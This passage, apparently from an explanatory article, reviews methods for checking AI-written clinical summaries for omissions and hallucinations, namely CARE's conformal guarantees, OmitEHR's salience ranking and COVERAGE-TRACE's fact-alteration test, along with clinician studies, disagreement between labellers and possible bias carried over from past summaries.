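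The share missed for a single record is the fraction of its true omissions that the software doesn't show, or zero if it has none. The calibration procedure, *Learn-Then-Test*, guarantees with 95% confidence that this share will average no more than 15% across future records. It tests pairs in a fixed order because searching freely for the best-looking pair could select one that did well by chance. The sample must contain at least 19 records because, with *n* records, even a perfect result has a probability of 0.85*ⁿ* under the test, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 19. The rule of three for suppressed alarms follows the same reasoning.

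CARE handles hallucinations separately, with *conformal risk control*. It flags summary sentences whose support score is at or below a threshold *λ*, and picks the smallest *λ* that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*λ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of sample records, *R* is the share of them with at least one unflagged hallucination, and *α* is the target. With 99 records and a target of 15%, at most 14 records may contain an unflagged hallucination, because (14 + 1)/100 is 15%. The extra 1 allows for the next, unlabelled record. This guarantee holds on average over repeated samples.

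Both guarantees assume that future records and the sample behave as if drawn at random from the same population. A new ward, note template or summarising model can break this assumption. The guarantees also hold only on average, not for each patient or group of patients, and they depend on GPT-5's labels being correct. On long documents, even when the omission target was met, at least one omission was not shown in 56% to 94% of cases.

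The bigger practical problem is how much reviewers have to read. CARE showed them 29% of the source sentences for consultations, but 62% to 72% for three sets of long documents. In one set of hospital records, the average record had about 359 sentences, and reviewers would have to read 236 of them. The guarantee holds, but a summary saves a doctor little time if she also has to read two-thirds of the record.

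### A test with three clinicians

The developers also asked three clinicians to complete 75 reviews of summaries, 37 of them with CARE's flags. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from each summary, then edited the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions without CARE, compared with 79.0% found by the clinicians and the software together. Reviews took about the same time with CARE (11.3 minutes) as without it (11.4 minutes).

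The 79.0% counts every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician did not act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). They highlighted about half of CARE's omission flags. When a model relabelled the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. CARE showed clinicians more missing facts, but there is no good evidence that more of those facts reached the final summary.

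Eleven minutes is also more than twice the time clinicians typically spend on a chart. Flags might help more when time is short, or clinicians might skip them.

### Learning importance from past summaries

Lin and colleagues developed OmitEHR, which learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, rather than relying on a language model's judgment. For 5,000 hospital stays, the researchers used a model to label each sentence in the notes as absent from the clinician's summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. They then trained a smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences a clinician would include.

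To check a new AI summary *B*, the software ranks every sentence in the source notes *S* by predicted salience, keeps the *K* highest, and has a language model check whether the summary covers each one. The possible omissions are

*O*(*B*) = Top*K*(*S*) ∩ {*s* : coverage(*s*, *B*) = 0}

These are the sentences in the top *K* that the summary doesn't cover at all. Lin and colleagues set *K* to 100, so the language model checks 100 sentences however long the record is. Checking each summary costs 3 to 13 cents.

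Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, these averages were 3.32 and 0.68.

Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made the candidate seem more important. The clinicians also weren't shown any candidates chosen to be unimportant, so we can't tell how readily they would have confirmed those too.

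The test measured how many candidates were real omissions, not how many omissions the software missed. With *K* at 100, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of the sentences labeled salient. Many of the other salient sentences may repeat the same facts, but a fact that appears only in them would never reach the coverage check.

### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, changes one fact in the source and measures whether the existing summary becomes less likely. For the knee patient, a researcher could change the sentence about the ulcer to say that the earlier painkiller gave her a severe rash instead. A summary that mentions the ulcer should then become less likely, but the four-line note should stay about as likely as before because it mentions neither the ulcer nor the rash.

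The method needs a model that reports the probability of each token (word fragment) in a given text. For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, it calculates the average log-probability

*ℓ*(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *X*, *s*₁ … *sₜ*₋₁)

and then the drop when the altered source *X′* replaces the original:

Δ = *ℓ*(*S* | *X*) − *ℓ*(*S* | *X′*)

If the average falls from −1.20 to −1.50, Δ is 0.30 and the summary probably covers the fact. If it falls only to −1.21, the summary probably omits it. Averaging Δ over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one replacement.

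On the 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, four models achieved an AUROC between 0.764 and 0.825. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers used alterations that belonged to other facts, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, which suggests that the method responds to the fact in question.

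The method also responds to wording. If a summary repeats a phrase from the source, rewording that phrase in the source makes the summary less likely, even if the meaning stays the same. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. It also tests one fact at a time, and someone has to choose the fact. It could check whether a summary kept a known allergy, but it can't find a missing ulcer history that no one thought to test for.

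### Who decides what matters

Clinicians' disagreement about what matters also affects these methods. In the OmitEHR review, at least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidate omissions, but both confirmed only 71. In the other 70 cases, only one clinician thought the fact was both missing and important.

Disagreement between labellers can decide whether a checker meets its target. When two clinicians labelled the same sample of consultations for CARE, the checker missed an average of 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's, against a target of 15%. The software and its thresholds were the same in both cases.

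Models also disagree about how important a detail is. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). With written definitions and examples, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger set. These instructions also made the models grade more severely, and the share of details that one model graded as critical rose from 51% to 64%.

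Greater agreement between models doesn't make their grades correct. The physician co-author regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context and the pipeline's grades, he raised this to six. He considered all ten clinically important, so the disagreement was mostly about which facts count as critical, and this determines which notes the pipeline flags.

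A written standard at least lets a hospital see and dispute the choice of which facts matter. That choice is harder to see in a model trained on past summaries, because it is implicit in thousands of examples, which also reflect whatever past clinicians tended to overlook. If hospital doctors rarely recorded that a patient lived alone on the third floor, the model would learn to rank such facts low. If they described women's illnesses more vaguely than men's, it might learn that the details matter less for women, and would then fail to flag a summary that left them out.

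Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the clinicians' summaries carry over into their labels. Their clinical review couldn't expose these gaps, because the reviewers judged only the sentences that the model had ranked highly. To find what the model misses, clinicians would have to read whole records. A quicker, partial test would be to change only the patient's gender in a set of records, as Rickman did with care notes, and see whether the same illnesses drop in the ranking.
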